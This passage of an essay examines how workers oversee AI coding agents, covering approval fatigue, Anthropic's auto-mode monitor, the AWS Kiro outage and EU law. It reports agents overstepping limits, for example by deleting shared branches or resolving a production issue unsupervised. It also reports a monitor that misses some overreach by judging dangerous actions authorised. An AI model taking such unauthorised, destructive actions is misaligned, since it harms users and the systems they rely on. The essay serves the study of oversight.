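An approved agent can still do harm if its instructions are vague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of mishaps with its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated lines of work on a piece of software). It tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

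Vague instructions also weaken automated checks. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, then blocks actions that look dangerous and unauthorised. Anthropic tested this second model on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user.

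People often give agents incomplete instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code and 500,000 completed turns. In about a third of the interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so 13 per cent of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude itself classified these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

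A monitor can't easily tell a careless omission from a deliberate one. If the employee with the weekly report left the late branch out of her instructions and corrected the figure by hand each week, the log would show only completed tasks.

Some users set limits before the agent starts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About half of those surveyed restricted agents in advance, for instance by putting certain folders off limits. But writing good limits is hard. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving actions one at a time or having an AI model review them.

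### Approval becomes a habit

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or change to a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them, so they evidently considered some of its proposals. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

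A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. To find out whether people were checking them, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

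Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. People caught only six that it had missed. Anthropic published these results to promote auto mode, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been protecting their own projects. However, the artificial setting less easily explains why they refused less often as they handled more requests.

An employee also usually loses less from a mistake than the company does. Suppose one request in 10,000 would cause $50,000 of damage, and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, or about 17 cents of an employee's time at $30 an hour. The average request then costs the company $5 in expected damage, so careful reading is well worth paying for. If the employee would lose only $500, through a smaller bonus or a damaged reputation, her expected loss is 5 cents. That is less than the value of the time she would spend reading,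 so she does better to click "approve" without reading carefully.

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. Anthropic's earlier analysis found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That may be right, though 17 per cent of all interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

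Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't necessarily review the actions it takes while working. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as running risky commands or reading files that contain passwords. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review. So did 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. An agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code for a reviewer to find.

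Developers who knew the risks weren't more careful, either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard of and how many requests they approved. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone or disrupt operations reported more unchecked approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

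Deadlines make oversight worse. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". A third of those surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and the true share may be higher, since some people may not have admitted it.

An agent's requests for approval can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, including some of the 80, the request gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command without explaining what the command would do to the files. Even a conscientious employee can approve such a request without understanding its effects.

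### A 13-hour outage at Amazon

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending, was interrupted for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a *Financial Times* investigation that drew on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, resolve an issue "without intervention". According to The Decoder, Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

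Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error". The company said that Kiro, its AI tool, asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also told The Stack that the incident was extremely limited and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use.

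The accounts differ on who was at fault, but in all of them both an engineer and the agent had more access than they should have had. The same permissions might have caused little trouble for years if the person holding them had used them rarely and cautiously.

### Faults that nobody reports

An engineer who reads that the company blamed an outage on "user error" has less reason to report the next near miss. If the employee with the weekly report finds a wrong figure, reporting it would also reveal her hidden agent, but she can correct the figure and say nothing. Her colleagues may then make the same mistake with their own agents, and the company will go on believing that agents handle such reports well.

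Employees' reports also supply the examples that companies use to test automated checks. Anthropic's 52 cases of an agent going too far came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. If employees approve everything and don't report what goes wrong, the company has fewer real failures to test its checks on, and the checks could look more reliable than they are.

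### Work that an AI will judge

A company could avoid some of these problems by having AI judge the finished work, but employees may respond to that too. For *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 people in November 2024 to describe 20 photographs each, in 150 to 400 characters. A description earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30 per cent for being interesting, effortful and accurate. The researchers told each participant, at random, that either ChatGPT or a human graduate would judge their descriptions. Both ChatGPT and three graduate students later graded every description out of 9, regardless of who was to award the bonus.

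| Average per description | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Time taken in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People with an AI judge wrote more in less time and pasted in text nearly twice as often, which suggests they used outside tools such as chatbots. ChatGPT graded their work lower, but the students graded it slightly higher.

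Length explains the disagreement. The students gave about 1 extra point for every 100 characters, and the descriptions written for an AI judge were 22 characters longer, which should have raised their average grade by about 0.22 points. It rose by only 0.10, so they were about 0.12 points worse than other descriptions of the same length. Almog and colleagues found lower quality at equal length whether they used the students' grades or ChatGPT's. But an employer who values the extra detail might reasonably care more about the students' overall grades, which were no worse.

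The students preferred descriptions with pasted text, so pasting didn't cause the drop in quality. Almog and colleagues suggest that people care more about impressing a person. Participants with a human judge said a high score made them happier, averaging 4.41 on a five-point scale compared with 4.09 for the others. The task was short and the judge was a stranger, so the effect could be quite different for an employee whose manager also reads her reports.

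ChatGPT graded all 4,160 descriptions for $11.67, plus a day's programming, while the three students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480.

### Remedies and their costs

Keeping safety logs apart from performance reviews gives an employee less reason to switch to a private account. A promise to keep them apart is easier to believe if a security team holds the logs and her manager can't open them. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to record which tools people use but never what they type. Even so, they warn that hourly records add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent, so a company has to decide how long to keep the records and who may search them. The evidence for separating logs from reviews is indirect and comes from cases such as the phone factory, where people hid useful methods from anyone who might blame them. The employer also gives up an easy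 source of information about performance, and it will probably want an exception for deliberate harm, which it should define narrowly in advance.

When a problem is common, reading a sample of what agents and employees produce works better than counting tokens or queries. At the medical-device company with the gamed quota, ten randomly chosen queries would have had about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one that was repeated or off-task. At the students' rates, one person could have read a random 5 per cent of the photo descriptions for only about $108. But sampling will probably miss rare dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 500 has only about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Reading employees' prompts also intrudes on their privacy far more than counting the prompts does.

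To catch rare dangers, a company needs to check every risky action, and software is better suited to this than a tired employee. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, auto mode, which makes such checks, wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. Anthropic still advises people to personally review important changes to live systems. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping to ask.

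Protected fault reporting would let employees describe a mistake without being punished for it. The protection would also have to cover the use of an unapproved agent to reach the people with most to hide, at least the first time and on condition that they stop using it. Some careless people would escape discipline, and somebody would have to read the reports and act on them. Anthropic's 52 cases show how useful such reports can be, but they don't show that protection produces more of them. A company could test this by introducing the protection in some departments before others.

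An approver who doesn't gain from speed isn't under pressure from the deadline, and Amazon's mandatory peer review is a step toward using such approvers. But Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, and a colleague on the same team may be rushing to meet the same deadline. Independence alone isn't enough, since Anthropic's testers had no work to deliver and still let most of the dangerous commands through.

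Approvers probably also need fewer and clearer requests. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company that required a second person's approval only for these would generate about eight requests per thousand actions. At five minutes each, they would take 40 minutes of a colleague's time, plus any delay they caused. Showing the approver the exact change may help too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to wave through four of the riskier kinds of action, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

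### What European law requires

An EU employer that monitors agents on staff computers is also monitoring its staff. The General Data Protection Regulation therefore requires it to have a legal basis, collect no more data than it needs and tell employees what it collects. Canale and Soulis point out that consent is rarely a suitable basis, because an employee can't freely refuse her employer. A notice that she clicks to acknowledge informs her but doesn't count as permission. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before it starts monitoring.

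The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those employers use to evaluate workers' performance or decide on promotion and dismissal. Article 26 requires employers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Both duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, the European Parliament and the Council both supported a delay to 2 December 2027 for these systems, so employers should check the date in the final text.

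A broader duty covers employers that use any AI system. From 2 February 2025, they had to take measures to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". According to Canale and Soulis, the Digital Omnibus softened this in July 2026 to a duty to support the development of that literacy.

An agent that only drafts a weekly report would not normally be high-risk under the Act, but an AI system that the employer used to rate the employee from the agent's logs probably would be.
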